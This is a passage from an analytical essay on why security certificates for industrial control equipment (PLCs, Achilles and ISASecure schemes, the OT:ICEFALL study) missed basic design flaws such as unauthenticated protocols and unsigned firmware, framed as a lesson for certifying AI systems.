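# Insecure Products with Security Certificates: The Record of Industrial Control Equipment and What It Suggests for Certifying AI Before Deployment

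## What a security certificate claims, and how industrial control equipment works

An industrial controller can hold a security certificate and still accept commands from anyone who can reach it over the network. Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023) examined 45 families of control products from ten major manufacturers in *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*. They found at least one trivial weakness in every family, although 74% of the products carried a certificate. Governments and companies now want tests and certificates for AI systems too, so it is worth knowing how the older ones could miss such weaknesses.

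### Sensors, controllers and the network between them

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment and processes, including power grids, pipelines, water works, assembly lines and office ventilation. Most of it works in a loop. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target (the "set point") and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve or a motor, which changes the level. Then the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency.

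The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives machines according to a loaded program. An engineer writes the program on another computer, the engineering workstation, and sends it to the PLC over the plant's network. Operators watch the process and adjust set points on screens, sometimes in a control centre far from the pipeline or substation. The PLC therefore has to accept commands over the network to open a valve, change a set point, stop, or run a new program, and anyone who can send those commands controls the physical process.

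The orders follow protocols, which are agreed formats for messages. Some protocols, like Modbus, are open, and many manufacturers support them. Others belong to a single company, such as Siemens's S7, Omron's FINS and Mitsubishi Electric's MELSEC-Q. To learn what a proprietary protocol allows, an outsider, including a certifier, needs either the manufacturer's documentation or a lot of time to work it out. Wetzels and colleagues recorded the traffic between devices and then reverse-engineered the software, because recordings don't show functions that nobody happened to use.

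*Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that many of these protocols, both open and proprietary, lack message authentication. A device receiving a command therefore cannot check who sent it or whether someone altered it on the way. Newer protocols and secure extensions of old ones include these checks, but plants have adopted them unevenly.

This was less reckless than it sounds because early OT ran on isolated networks with specialised hardware, and locked doors provided much of the protection that passwords provide elsewhere. Then standard networking became cheap, managers wanted production data, and engineers wanted to fix problems from home, so equipment designed for isolation was connected to other networks. That equipment stays in use for a long time. Office computers last three to five years, while NIST gives OT components 10 to 15, and whole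 systems can last more than 20. Updating them is slow because the owner has to test each update thoroughly and plan the outage days or weeks ahead. Some older devices lack the memory or computing power to run encryption.

Owners therefore put most of their effort into securing the perimeter with firewalls and separate network zones. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, call this a "walled garden". They think it pragmatic, given the cost of replacing equipment, but it leaves defenceless devices behind a single barrier. That barrier is also incomplete. Their search of an internet-scanning database found 68,243 OT devices that anyone could reach from the public internet. Some were decoys set up by security researchers, and the database identifies only known decoys, so the true number is somewhat lower.

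*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an April advisory from the FBI, CISA and NSA, reported that attackers had disrupted internet-connected PLCs in several critical sectors, partly by tampering with the data on operators' screens. The advisory
 covered Rockwell Automation's controllers, and in July the agencies widened the warning to include those of Schneider Electric, Siemens and possibly others.

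### Insecure design and coding bugs

A coding bug is a mistake in which the programmer writes something other than what they meant. The textbook example is the buffer overflow, in which a program reserves memory for a message of a certain length but does not check the length of the message it receives. An overlong message overwrites neighbouring memory, which can crash the device or change what it does. The manufacturer issues a patch that adds the missing check, and the product then works as its designers intended.

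A product is insecure by design when its design omits a basic protection or includes it in a form that cannot work. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, described a simple example in *3S-Software CoDeSys Improper Access Control* (2012). CoDeSys is third-party software that runs on PLCs and engineering workstations, and according to the alert, a PLC running it would accept configuration changes without authentication. The code loaded new configurations as intended, but the design had no step for checking who had sent them. Adding that step usually means changing the protocol, and then every workstation that uses the old version has to change as well.

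Dale Peterson's *Insecure By Design* (2013) shows what this looks like to an owner. Many PLCs have a physical key switch. In the "Run" position, nobody can change the program remotely. In the "Remote" position, the owner's engineers can, and so can anyone else who gets onto the network. An owner whose pumping station is half a day's drive away has a good reason to leave the key in "Remote". The owner would like a position that admits only the engineers, but the design does not offer one.

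Peterson was answering two colleagues, Jake Brodsky and Joel Langill, who thought it unfair to single out the controller when what matters is the security of the whole plant. They have a point about the short term. Peterson gave his own clients a list of protective measures for the next six months and advised them to replace their controllers over one to three years. But a certificate on the controller is a claim about the controller itself, so good firewalls don't justify it. Replacement did not always help either. Peterson recalls a client who bought new PLCs in 2009 and could choose only from insecure models.

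Peterson's consultancy, Digital Bond, organised Project Basecamp, the research that made the problem famous, and presented it in January 2012. Dale Peterson's *PLC Security* records that six researchers looked for weaknesses in seven field devices, one of which stopped working early on. They found weak authentication and built-in backdoors, as well as ordinary bugs such as buffer overflows. ICS-CERT's *S4 Disclosure of PLC Vulnerabilities in Major ICS Vendors* reported that the equipment was used in the energy, water, chemical and nuclear sectors, among others. Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL*, a much larger study ten years later, credits Basecamp with coining the phrase "insecure by design". Seven devices is a small sample, but the finding has held up. CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), a buying guide from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners abroad, still lists weak authentication and insecure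 old protocols as common weaknesses of OT products.

### The parts of a certificate

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. A certificate therefore claims only that the product met the specified requirements. Whether the product is secure depends on what those requirements were, and on several other things that the label rarely lists.

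Requirements can be detailed or very general, and they determine which failures count. Anderson and Fuloria give the example of high-security door locks in *Certification and Evaluation*. The American standards required a lock to resist picking for a set time but did not mention "bumping", a different technique that opens most such locks, so a lock could meet the standard and still be easy to open. In the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying computer products, a document called a protection profile sets the requirements by stating which threats to assume and what protection the product must provide against them.

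The target of evaluation is the exact part, version and configuration that the assessor examined. A controller's certificate might cover one model with one version of its built-in software, and only the connection to the operators' screens but not the one engineers use to load programs. The manufacturer's brochure may well show the certification logo next to the whole controller.

The assessor may be a government laboratory or a private company. ISO/IEC defines a third party as one that is independent of the product's provider and has no interest in using the product. It defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, a definition that does not cover who pays the assessor. Under the Common Criteria, manufacturers pay commercial laboratories to do the lower-level evaluations, which gives the laboratories some reason to be lenient with their customers.

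Many schemes also award an assurance level. Security specialists use "assurance" to mean an estimate of how likely a system is to fail in a particular way. Depending on the scheme, the level grades how much scrutiny lies behind the conclusion or how strong an attacker the product should withstand. Each scheme defines its own levels, so a "level 3" from one can't be compared with a "level 3" from another. Anderson and Fuloria complain that certifications too often grade the development process rather than the product, based on whether the programmers followed some method and filled in the forms. A well-documented process can still produce a controller that accepts commands without checking who sent them.

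Finally, a certificate's validity is limited because it describes one version of a product at one date, a serious limit for a machine with a 15-year working life. The manufacturer may change the software after certification, leaving a certificate for a version nobody runs any more, or the software may stay the same while attackers get better. ISO/IEC did not add the term "expiry" to its vocabulary until the 2020 edition.

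Three words that buyers easily mix up have separate meanings here:

- Certification is conformity assessment in which an independent body issues the certificate.
- In a self-declaration the manufacturer itself states that the product meets the requirements. Hiring a consultant does not change this if the consultant works under the manufacturer's control.
- An audit is an examination against criteria fixed beforehand. It may end in a certificate, or in a report that only the client reads.

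Wetzels and colleagues came across several products marketed as having security "based on" IEC 62443, the main family of security standards for control equipment, whose makers had not certified them to the advertised levels. ISO/IEC notes that even a real certificate does not by itself give the buyer any contractual or legal guarantee.

### Why buyers want certificates, and when they can trust them

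The manufacturer of a controller knows whether it checks who is sending it commands, but a buyer can't tell by looking at it, and finding out takes a good deal of skilled work. Economists call this asymmetric information, and Anderson and Fuloria explain its effect with George Akerlof's example of the used-car market.

A town has 100 used cars for sale. Fifty are good and worth $2,000 each, and fifty are "lemons" that keep breaking down and are worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which kind they have, but buyers cannot tell, so a buyer might offer the average value of $1,500. Hardly anyone will sell a good car at that price, so nearly all the cars left on the market are lemons, and the price falls towards $1,000.

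If controllers work like cars, a manufacturer that spends money on authentication cannot charge for it, and will be tempted to stop. Peterson's client, with nothing but insecure models on offer, is what one would expect to see in such a market. (It is also what one would see if most customers never asked for anything better.)

Certificates are meant to repair this by letting good sellers prove themselves. Anderson and Fuloria explain that this works only if the certificate is cheaper for the maker of a good product to obtain than for the maker of a bad one. Suppose buyers in Akerlof's town will pay $2,000 for a certified car and $1,000 for any other. If a certificate costs $100 for a good car and $1,100 for a lemon, because the lemon needs a new engine to pass, owners of good cars will get one and keep $1,900. The owner of a lemon would spend $1,100 to gain $1,000, and so won't get one. If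 the certificate instead costs $100 for every car, all the lemons get one too, and once buyers catch on they go back to offering $1,500. The certificate has to cost the bad seller more than it adds to the price. If it cost a lemon's owner $600, it would still fail, even though owners of good cars pay less, because the lemon's owner would gain $400 by getting one.

In 2006 Ben Edelman found that websites carrying the TRUSTe seal, an industry endorsement meant to mark them as safe, were more than twice as likely to be malicious as websites picked at random. Getting the seal cost a dishonest operator less than cleaning up the site.

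The test is the main thing that makes a certificate hard for a bad manufacturer to get. In functional testing, the assessor checks that a feature is present and works in normal use, but doesn't try to defeat it. A controller with a login that anyone can bypass therefore passes as easily as one with a secure login. An assessor has to attack the login to tell them apart.

Anderson and Fuloria were fairly hopeful about certificates for control equipment when they were new, because plant owners have good reason to demand meaningful ones. Owners are powerful customers who know their systems and bear the losses if a saboteur gets in. The number of certified products with basic weaknesses suggests that having such customers was not enough.

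Anyone judging a certificate, whether for a controller or an AI model, needs to ask what the assessor examined, how hard the assessor tried to break it, and what buyers took the certificate to mean. A good answer to one question does not make up for poor answers to the others. IBM's 4758, a device for guarding cryptographic keys, was the first product to reach the top level of the US government's FIPS 140 scheme. Certification at that level is a claim that no known technique, including drilling, will extract the keys. Anderson and other researchers found a way to extract them through the software. The certificate covered only the hardware, and most of IBM's customers had not known that.

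## The OT:ICEFALL study of flaws in certified control equipment

Forescout sells software that monitors industrial networks for attacks. In June 2022 its research group, Vedere Labs, published OT:ICEFALL, a study of 56 flaws in the products of ten manufacturers. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of security research, said in SecurityWeek's *From Basecamp to Icefall* that his team wanted to know how much had changed in the ten years since Project Basecamp, and he thought little had.

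Dos Santos, his colleague Jos Wetzels and Mohammad Ghafari of TU Clausthal in Germany then wrote the 2023 paper on 45 product families. They count 53 CVEs, which are numbered entries in a public catalogue that owners use to check whether their equipment has a known security flaw and whether a fix exists. The project ended in June 2023, and *Concluding OT:ICEFALL* (Wetzels and Hassanien, 2023) gives the final total as 61 flaws and 13 manufacturers.

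### The choice of products and the method

The researchers picked products that were common on the networks of Forescout's customers, who include large companies and operators of public infrastructure. The results therefore describe installed equipment, some of it designed long ago, and newer designs may be more secure.

In the paper, Wetzels and colleagues count all 45 products as ones they inspected. But in 2022 Forescout described 36 product families from its own research and nine from earlier work, which add up to 45. Products tend to enter the security literature because somebody has found a flaw in them, so it is less surprising that all nine from earlier work had flaws than that all 36 others did.

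For each product, the team read manuals and regulatory reports and listed the security features, including some that manufacturers don't advertise as such, like a key switch on the front of a controller. They then operated the equipment, worked out its protocols and checked whether each device verified who was sending a command and whether that person was allowed to send it. They also checked whether an attacker could read passwords by eavesdropping, alter messages on the way or put the device out of action. They listed the most dangerous commands, such as those that stop the controller or replace its software, and checked whether the protections covered them.

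A second person checked every finding. The team also tested findings by experiment and sent them to the manufacturers, who knew the products better and could object.

Most of the effort went into understanding the protocols. Forescout added up the time for 17 product families. A simple proprietary protocol took between one day and two person-weeks, while a complex system with several protocols took five to six person-months. Forescout estimates that a certification assessor typically spends between a few days and two weeks on functional security tests of all the relevant interfaces. Without the manufacturer's documentation, an assessor could spend all of that time on one protocol. A certification scheme could require the documentation, which would shorten the job a great deal.

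Attackers probably need less time than Forescout did. Its researchers wanted to understand each protocol thoroughly so that the company's software could inspect the traffic, but someone who only wants to stop a controller can skip most of that work. Criminals can also buy the equipment second-hand on eBay, as Dos Santos pointed out.

### What was wrong with the products

Nine of the 56 flaws were protocols with no authentication. The largest group, 38%, let an attacker get passwords or other credentials, usually because the product sent them over the network unencrypted or had a fixed password built into its software. Another 21% let an attacker tamper with the firmware, the built-in software that runs the device, and 14% let an attacker run any code on it.

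So many of these products did have a login, which would have passed functional testing but gave little protection.

The firmware results were poor too. A manufacturer can sign updates with a secret key so that the device refuses any update without a valid signature. Wetzels and colleagues found that 78% of the families they could assess lacked this protection. In many of the cases they reported, the device relied on a checksum, a number calculated from the file. A checksum reveals accidental damage, but anyone who alters the file on purpose can calculate a new one. Only 51% required any authentication before an update, even counting fixed built-in passwords, and 62% took updates over Ethernet, the ordinary plant network.

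None of the systems checked a signature on the control program that the engineer loads. The key switch that Peterson described could have helped, but only 17% of devices had one with separate positions for running a program and loading a new one. Most of the study's safety systems, which shut a plant down in an emergency, did have such a switch.

Wetzels and colleagues say that every product had at least one "trivial" flaw. They do not formally define the word, but their examples are fixed passwords, weak encryption and missing authentication, which a competent security tester would look for early on. "Trivial" refers to how easy the flaws are to find, but some of them give an attacker complete control of the device.

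### Disputes with manufacturers

The manufacturers disputed some of the findings. They persuaded the researchers in fewer than five cases. In 11 to 14 others, the two sides did not agree and the researchers published anyway. Those unresolved cases make up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the findings, and most involved two manufacturers.

Some manufacturers disputed whether the reported issues were vulnerabilities. Yokogawa refused to assign a CVE for unsigned firmware in its STARDOM controllers, and Emerson did not regard five of the reported issues as vulnerabilities. Some manufacturers argue that an insecure option is not a vulnerability if they keep it for compatibility with older equipment. That is understandable, since a customer with 20-year-old workstations needs the old protocol. But both sides can agree on how such a device behaves, and an owner needs to know this to protect the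 device, whether or not the manufacturer calls the behaviour a vulnerability.

Manufacturers were aware of many of the design flaws but had neither told their users nor issued CVEs, according to SC Media's *New audit finds vendors aware of nearly 60 OT vulnerabilities*. Dos Santos said that when his team reported an unauthenticated protocol, the manufacturer always replied that it already knew. Customers were in much the same position as the buyers in Akerlof's used-car market, who know less about a car's quality than the seller does.

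### Advisories and patches

The researchers first notified the manufacturers on 10 March 2022 and disclosed the flaws publicly on 21 June. JTEKT, Phoenix Contact and Siemens published security advisories that day. Wetzels and Hassanien report that advisories appeared an average of 75 days after the public announcement. A few very late ones raise that average, and six of the eleven they list appeared within 35 days. Schneider Electric took 322 days to publish an advisory on one protocol. Motorola never responded to the researchers, who had to go through CISA.

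The average also leaves out Emerson's Ovation control system, because Emerson had published nothing about it by June 2023. CISA's *ICSA-24-158-02* (2024), an advisory on Ovation, came out almost two years after the announcement. Counting that advisory as the missing entry raises the average to about 128 days.

One manufacturer withheld its information for months because it had no patch ready. The usual argument for waiting is that announcing a flaw without a patch tells attackers about something owners can't fix. Wetzels and colleagues answer that the flaw is in the owner's plant whether or not anybody announces it. Their answer is stronger for OT than for office software, because an owner who knows that a controller lacks authentication can put it behind a stricter firewall without waiting for a patch.

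Vulnerability records also left out manufacturers that used another company's flawed software. Many manufacturers build their controllers around ProConOS, Phoenix Contact software that runs the control program. CVEs from 2014 and 2019 described flaws in its protocols but named only Phoenix Contact's own products. Forescout listed twelve other manufacturers that use ProConOS or its protocols, so an owner of one of their controllers could search the CVE catalogue for it without finding these flaws.

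When patches did arrive, some were poor. Wetzels and Hassanien explain that manufacturers often test a patch against the demonstration attack researchers sent them, so the patch may stop that attack without fixing the underlying flaw. Emerson's ControlWave controllers originally sent passwords unencrypted. Emerson introduced a second scheme and later a third, but both were also broken. It did not publicly explain what was wrong with the second scheme when it introduced the third, and the second scheme's flaw had no CVE until Forescout reported it. Yokogawa's STARDOM controllers received two CVEs in 2018 for fixed passwords on one interface, and in 2022 Forescout found another fixed password on the same interface.

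Manufacturers can also be certified to IEC 62443-4-1, the part of the standard that covers how they develop products. It requires complete patches and a search for related flaws elsewhere in the product. Wetzels and Hassanien found incomplete patches from companies that held this certification. They say that nobody has counted enough cases to know whether this is common. In a related set of examples, the products were older than their manufacturers' certificates, and they suspect that companies apply the certified process only to new products.

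### Which certificates the products held

Forescout reports that 74% of the affected product families had some form of security certification, and Wetzels and colleagues repeat the figure for their 45 families. But 74% can't have been calculated from 45 families, because 33 of 45 would be 73% and 34 would be 76%.

Forescout's report names four schemes and charts the share of each. *A Summary of Forescout’s OT*, by Slavin, gives these shares as percentages. Slavin runs an email security company and had no part in the study, so the figures are second-hand, but they help check the number of families. With 45 families, one would be 2% and two would be 4%, so no scheme could have the 3% that Slavin reports. Of the numbers up to 45, only 34 produces all of the percentages. It also produces the total of 74%, which is 25 out of 34.

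| Certificate | Share of families | Families, if there were 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Achilles Communications, level 1 | 26% | 9 |
| Achilles Communications, level 2 | 18% | 6 |
| ISASecure, for components | 12% | 4 |
| ISASecure, for whole systems | 6% | 2 |
| CSPN, a French government scheme | 3% | 1 |
| None | 26% | 9 |
| Missing from Slavin's list | 9% | 3 |

The three missing families may have held more than one certificate, or a kind that Slavin left out. Either way, the main result is that at least 15 of the 25 certified families held an Achilles certificate. Achilles tests whether a device keeps working when it receives malformed or excessive network traffic, and does not examine authentication. An assessor could therefore carry out the test perfectly and correctly certify a controller that accepts commands from anyone on the network.

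If Slavin's numbers are right, the 74% figure mixes two problems. For most of the certified families, the certificate covered something other than the flaws Forescout found. Wetzels and colleagues make the more serious charge that the others, which were certified under IEC 62443, had flaws that the standard should have caught. The ISASecure certificates are the ones based on that standard, so the charge rests on six families, or nine if all the missing ones belong in this group. Six families are enough to show that certified products can have such flaws, but too few to estimate how often they do.

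Wetzels and Hassanien also list several products with level 2 Achilles certificates in which other studies found shallow flaws in the handling of network traffic, which is what the test is supposed to examine.

### Replies from the industry

Much of the industry was unsurprised. Industrial Cyber's *OT:ICEFALL vulnerabilities raise few eyebrows, though OT cybersecurity defenses must be bolstered* collected several responses. Marco Ayala of the consultancy 1898 & Co. said that most of the industry had known about these designs for over a decade, and that manufacturers had been adding protection around them. He preferred "slow to adapt" to "insecure by design". Richard Robinson, the head of the monitoring company Cynalytica, said that networks had gradually spread into OT, whose designers never expected them.

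This is fair to the original designers, but it is a weaker defence of a company still selling the product in 2022, and it does not justify the certificates. Even if everybody in the industry knew the controllers lacked authentication, a buyer from outside it could reasonably think a security certificate meant they had it. Robinson said that certification had always been "the low bar".

Other critics thought the study created work. In The Register's *What to do about inherent security flaws in critical infrastructure?* (2022), Ron Fabela of SynSaber, another OT security company, explained what happens when a new CVE appears. The owner of a power grid or pipeline has to find out whether it has the product, which can be slow when the equipment is spread over many sites. If it does, it has to conduct an internal review, then respond to CISA and plan improvements. A coding bug may have a patch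 at the end of this process, but Modbus was never meant to have authentication, so there is no patch to install. In Tech Newsday's *Many OT products are ‘insecure by design,’ say researchers* (2022), Fabela said this one missing feature could generate thousands of CVEs across the industry, though he also praised the report as well constructed.

Forescout replies that owners need to know how a product is insecure as well as that it is. An attacker who can change a set point may still trigger alarms or hit built-in limits, while one who can run code on the controller may be able to bypass them. Without CVEs, an owner who works through the catalogue in order will fix small bugs and never reach the big design flaws. Both sides have a point, and Dale Peterson's *How should ICS-CERT handle insecure by design* (2011) had already suggested a way to satisfy them. The government would issue one advisory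 for each insecure protocol, and the advisories for individual products would refer to it, so an owner would have one Modbus problem to deal with instead of hundreds.

A third reply is that good defences around the controller make up for its weaknesses. Yair Attar of the security company OTORIO noted that most of the affected devices sit deep inside the plant, where other controls can protect them. Armis' *OT:ICEFALL shields up the FUD the duds and what to care about* was harsher, calling the flaws old problems repackaged that ordinary network hygiene would handle. Armis also argued that CISA had thought only five advisories worth issuing, but CISA later listed 17.

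Wetzels and Hassanien accept part of this argument. They describe a substation where anyone on the network can already open the circuit breakers through an unauthenticated protocol. A flaw in the same device's web page that also lets an attacker open them hardly matters, and patching it would waste a planned outage. But a flaw that lets the attacker permanently disable the device is worth patching, even if the protocol stays as it is. Operators can close an opened breaker from the control room, whereas somebody has to drive out to replace a disabled device.

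Authentication also has limits. Reid Wightman, one of the Basecamp researchers, pointed out in The Register that an attacker who takes over the engineering workstation can send commands the controller will accept as genuine. If the connection is encrypted, the owner's monitoring tools can no longer show what the attacker loaded. He said there was no sign of widespread abuse at the time, but that is less reassuring after the American warnings of 2026 about attacks on internet-connected controllers.

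Forescout sells network monitoring, which is among its recommendations, and the other companies in this argument, Armis, Cynalytica and SynSaber, compete for the same customers. CISA and the manufacturers published advisories on most of the flaws, so the evidence for those doesn't come only from Forescout. Its commercial interest is a better reason to be careful about how alarming the results are, and about the claim that certificates give buyers a false sense of security. Forescout has since advertised a Common Criteria certificate for its own OT monitoring product.

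### What a buyer could learn from the certificates

A certificate helps a buyer avoid bad products only if good products are more likely to have one. In this study, every product family, certified or not, had at least one trivial flaw, so a buyer could not have used a certificate to tell whether a product had such a flaw.

The sample is small and not random. If 11% of all certified products were free of trivial flaws, a random sample of 25 would still have flaws in every product about one time in 20. By the same reasoning, as many as 28% of uncertified product families could be free of such flaws, since the study covered only nine. The study can rule out the idea that certified products are mostly free of basic flaws, at least among the kinds of equipment that Forescout's customers use, but certified products could still be modestly better or worse than uncertified ones.

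The study also leaves open whether certified products are better than uncertified ones, because Wetzels and colleagues do not compare the number or severity of flaws in the two groups. If the certified families had one flaw each and the uncertified ones had five, or if the certified products leaked passwords while the others let an attacker run any code, the headline result would still be that every product has a trivial flaw. Nothing in the study contradicts Ayala's belief that certification has done some good by showing manufacturers problems in their hardware and code that they then had to fix.

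The number of published flaws depends partly on how long researchers look, so counting them would not settle whether certified products are more secure. Emerson products had 21 of the 52 flaws that Forescout described in 2022, but the researchers also looked at more product families from Emerson than from any other manufacturer. A fair comparison would give testers the same amount of time with each product, preferably without telling them which ones had certificates. It would also compare products of similar age and purpose, since a manufacturer may choose to certify its newest designs.

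Counting by family is also a problem because certificates usually cover single models. A family may count as certified when some of its models are not, so some of the flaws could be in products that no assessor examined. That would excuse the assessor more than the manufacturer, who benefits if buyers associate the certificate with the whole family.

The researchers also did not ask buyers what they believed. Wetzels and Hassanien worry that owners who see a certificate will feel less need for firewalls and monitoring, which would leave the plant worse off than it would be without the certificate. That is plausible, but it is a guess about behaviour, and an experienced plant engineer may treat every controller as defenceless, certified or not. The danger is greater for the buyers certificates are meant to help, who rely on the label because they can't judge the product themselves.

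Forescout proposes that certifiers refuse to certify any product whose design defeats a security feature they examined. It also proposes that the description of any assurance level based only on functional testing include that fact. This second change would require no extra testing.

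## The Achilles certificate: a test of network robustness

Most of the certified products in Forescout's study held an Achilles Communications Certification, which the Vancouver company Wurldtech launched in 2007. At the time, many controllers crashed when they received unexpected network traffic. Dale Peterson, whose consultancy was a Wurldtech partner, wrote at the launch that many clients told him not to bother testing their controllers, because they knew the controllers would fail. IT departments sometimes crashed controllers by accident when they scanned the network.

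His simplest example is a broadcast, a message addressed to every device on the network. A controller that doesn't need broadcasts can safely ignore them, but some controllers froze when they received one and had to be restarted. Most manufacturers checked that their products handled correct messages. Testing how a product handles incorrect messages is harder because a message can be wrong in so many ways, and plant owners were unlikely to buy expensive tools and spend weeks doing it themselves.

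### How the test worked

Level 1, the basic certificate, covered six protocols: Ethernet, ARP, IP, ICMP, TCP and UDP. ABB (2007) listed them when one of its controllers passed. These protocols move data between machines, regardless of what the data means. Ethernet carries it across the local network, IP gets it to the right machine, and TCP and UDP get it to the right program on that machine. ARP and ICMP do supporting jobs, such as looking up addresses and reporting errors. The software that handles these protocols is called a TCP/IP stack.

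Wurldtech's test platform generated its messages from a "grammar", a complete formal description of a protocol. Level 1 had more than 30 million tests, and a controller had to pass all of them to be certified. Peterson contrasted this with the work of Lluis Mora, a researcher who wrote 24 tests for OPC servers, which pass data between control systems. Those tests found flaws in a third of the servers. An expert's guesses can therefore be very efficient, but they leave nearly all possible messages untried. A grammar lets the tester state which possible messages the tests have covered.

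Level 2 added more tests, heavier floods of traffic and stricter pass criteria. As of December 2012, the tester programmed the controller to switch one output on and off every half-second, and to move the voltage on another up and down in one-second steps. While the controller did so, the platform sent it malformed packets and floods of traffic, and monitored whether the outputs stayed on schedule. A drift of more than 4% in the on-off cycle triggered a warning. The platform also checked that the network link stayed up, that the controller answered pings (short messages asking whether a device is there), and that its TCP and UDP ports still responded.

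The criteria depended on how heavy the traffic was. The manufacturer could name a packet rate above which the controller would start discarding traffic. Everything had to stay normal up to that rate, but above it the controller could be slow to answer pings or accept connections, as long as the outputs and the link stayed normal. A manufacturer that named no rate had to meet the stricter criteria throughout. Relaxing the criteria under heavy traffic is sensible for a machine whose main job is to hold a valve in position, though letting the manufacturer name the rate gave it some say in how strict the test was.

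Wurldtech also granted exceptions. Suppose a controller accepts only a fixed number of connections at once, and a test tries to open more. The platform then can't open its own connection to check the port, and records a warning even though the controller is working as designed. To get an exception, the manufacturer had to supply the design documents, and Wurldtech had to compare them with the observed behaviour and agree that the design was reasonable. The final certification report listed the exceptions.

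### Who did the testing

At first Wurldtech's own laboratory ran the tests, sometimes at the manufacturer's site. It held back the first results until May 2007 so that no manufacturer would be the only one with a certificate. *Wurldtech Labs awards six controllers Achilles Certification* (2007) announced the first six certified products, three of them from Yokogawa.

In May 2012 Wurldtech accredited a laboratory at Siemens, one of the largest manufacturers of controllers, to perform the certification tests. A Siemens manager said in the press release that testing in-house would get more secure products to market faster (Dark Reading, 2012). All but one of the certificates in Siemens' *List of Achilles certified products* (2018) date from after the accreditation, but the list does not show which laboratory tested each product. Letting a manufacturer test its own products is less worrying here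 than in an audit because a machine checks most of the criteria, though the laboratory still has to set up the device and report the results honestly.

General Electric, which also makes controllers, bought Wurldtech in May 2014. GE (2014) promised that Wurldtech would "operate autonomously", and the scheme later became part of the company's software business, GE Digital. In 2018, GE allowed a Japanese security company, NRI Secure, to run the whole process, including issuing certificates (GE, 2018). GE told manufacturers that certification would set them apart from competitors and give them access to customers who required it.

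The programme was apparently still running in June 2023, when Wetzels and Hassanien wrote about it in the present tense. GE has since finished splitting into three companies, and it is unclear whether any of them still issues the certificates.

### What the certificate left out

Level 1 did not test the protocols used to command a controller, such as Modbus or Siemens's S7. A command to open a valve belongs to one of these protocols and travels inside the six that Level 1 covered. A stranger can stop the controller with a correctly formed command.

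Peterson explained at the launch that control protocols were omitted because controllers use different ones, so including them would have made comparisons between products unfair. He still thought testing them was essential, because manufacturers were much less likely to have tested them as thoroughly as Ethernet or IP. Wurldtech therefore offered add-ons for three control protocols, including Modbus, and planned more. A controller that also passed the Modbus tests would be certified to "Level 1 + Modbus/TCP", and Peterson advised buyers to look for the protocols they intended to use.

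Siemens's list suggests that this did not catch on, at least at Siemens. It covers dozens of controllers and other devices, and every entry with a field for "Additional Protocols" has "N/A" in it. The controllers need at least one other protocol to do their job, so "N/A" presumably means that nobody tested any for the certificate. A buyer of one of these controllers therefore had evidence that it would survive a badly formed TCP packet, but none about how it would handle a badly formed S7 message or about who could send it a valid one.

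The gap matters even to a buyer who cares only about crashes. *Controller Stop Halt Security Vulnerability*, a bulletin about the PACSystems controllers that Emerson now sells, describes a flaw that lets an attacker halt the controller over the network. Achilles was meant to prevent this kind of failure, but the attacker reaches the flaw through a protocol called SRTP, which is not on Level 1's list.

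Level 2 did not close the gap. In 2007 Wurldtech planned for Level 2 to cover the protocols that engineers use to manage controllers, such as the web protocol HTTP, but Siemens's description of the finished Level 2 mentions only more tests, faster floods and more pass criteria.

Some of the limits concern how much of the product was tested. One of Siemens's certificates is for a software controller that shares a computer with a copy of Windows 7, and according to a note in the list, it covers only the controller. An attack on Windows would be outside the target of evaluation, although the customer bought both in one box. Manufacturers could also submit a device with some of its features switched off. Plant owners asked Wurldtech to test every protocol on the device, and Peterson recommended this to manufacturers, but the decision was up to the manufacturers.

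Wurldtech published a list of the products that passed and disclosed failures only to whoever had submitted the product. A buyer who found a controller missing from the list could not tell whether it had failed or had never been tested.

### How manufacturers advertised it

The certificate for Emerson's PACSystems controllers includes a disclaimer that it rests on "limited testing" and applies only to the version it names. Advertisements made broader claims. When the controller in Emerson's DeltaV system passed Level 1 in 2007, Emerson (2007) announced that the test "assesses the overall security of automation controllers". Fifteen years later, Forescout reported fixed passwords in DeltaV controllers. The hardware and software had probably changed considerably by then, but Level 1 did not look for fixed passwords in any version.

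The 2012 press release about Siemens's laboratory said customers looked to the certificate as "proof of the security and robustness" of Siemens's products. The claim about robustness is fair. In *Mark VIe Embedded Controller Security Certification* (2011), a fact sheet about a turbine controller, GE called Achilles an "international standard", although it was one company's test programme, and advertised the Level 1 certificate as "independent verification" of security. The tester, Wurldtech, was independent of GE in 2011, but GE bought it in May 2014 and kept the phrase when it revised the fact sheet that July.

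These documents usually also described the tests accurately. GE's fact sheet lists the two kinds of test, malformed packets and floods, and ABB's announcement names all six protocols. An engineer who knows what ARP is could work out from ABB's list that the tests did not cover the login, but a purchasing manager would probably remember the words "security certification" in the headline.

Even critics of the scheme have made it sound broader than it was. Wetzels and colleagues describe Achilles as "similar to, but not based on" IEC 62443-4-2, the part of the standard that sets security requirements for components. Those requirements include authentication, which Achilles did not test, so the two have little in common except that both are meant to keep devices running.

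### Flaws in the software that the test did cover

Achilles does not test whether a product requires a login. But Wetzels and Hassanien also found products that had passed the test and still had flaws in the very software it exercised.

They named six products with Level 2 certificates. Four are equipment: a Siemens power meter, a Schneider Electric motor drive, an ABB controller and a family of Rockwell communications modules. The other two, VxWorks 7 and Nucleus, are operating systems that manufacturers build into their devices. In three well-known investigations, researchers had found flaws in the TCP/IP stacks of all six. Urgent/11 is a group of flaws in VxWorks that its maker, Wind River, disclosed in 2019. Ripple20 is a similar group in a stack from Treck, and Project Memoria was Forescout's own study of many stacks. Some of these flaws do more than crash a device. Emerson warned in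 *"URGENT/11" Vulnerabilities in PACSystems RX3i and RSTi-EP* (2019) that attackers might be able to run their own code on its controllers.

Wetzels and Hassanien call the flaws shallow, meaning that even basic fuzz testing (sending a device large amounts of malformed input to see what breaks) should have found them. They conclude that the certificates cast "serious doubt" on the testing behind them. There are more innocent explanations, some of them quite good.

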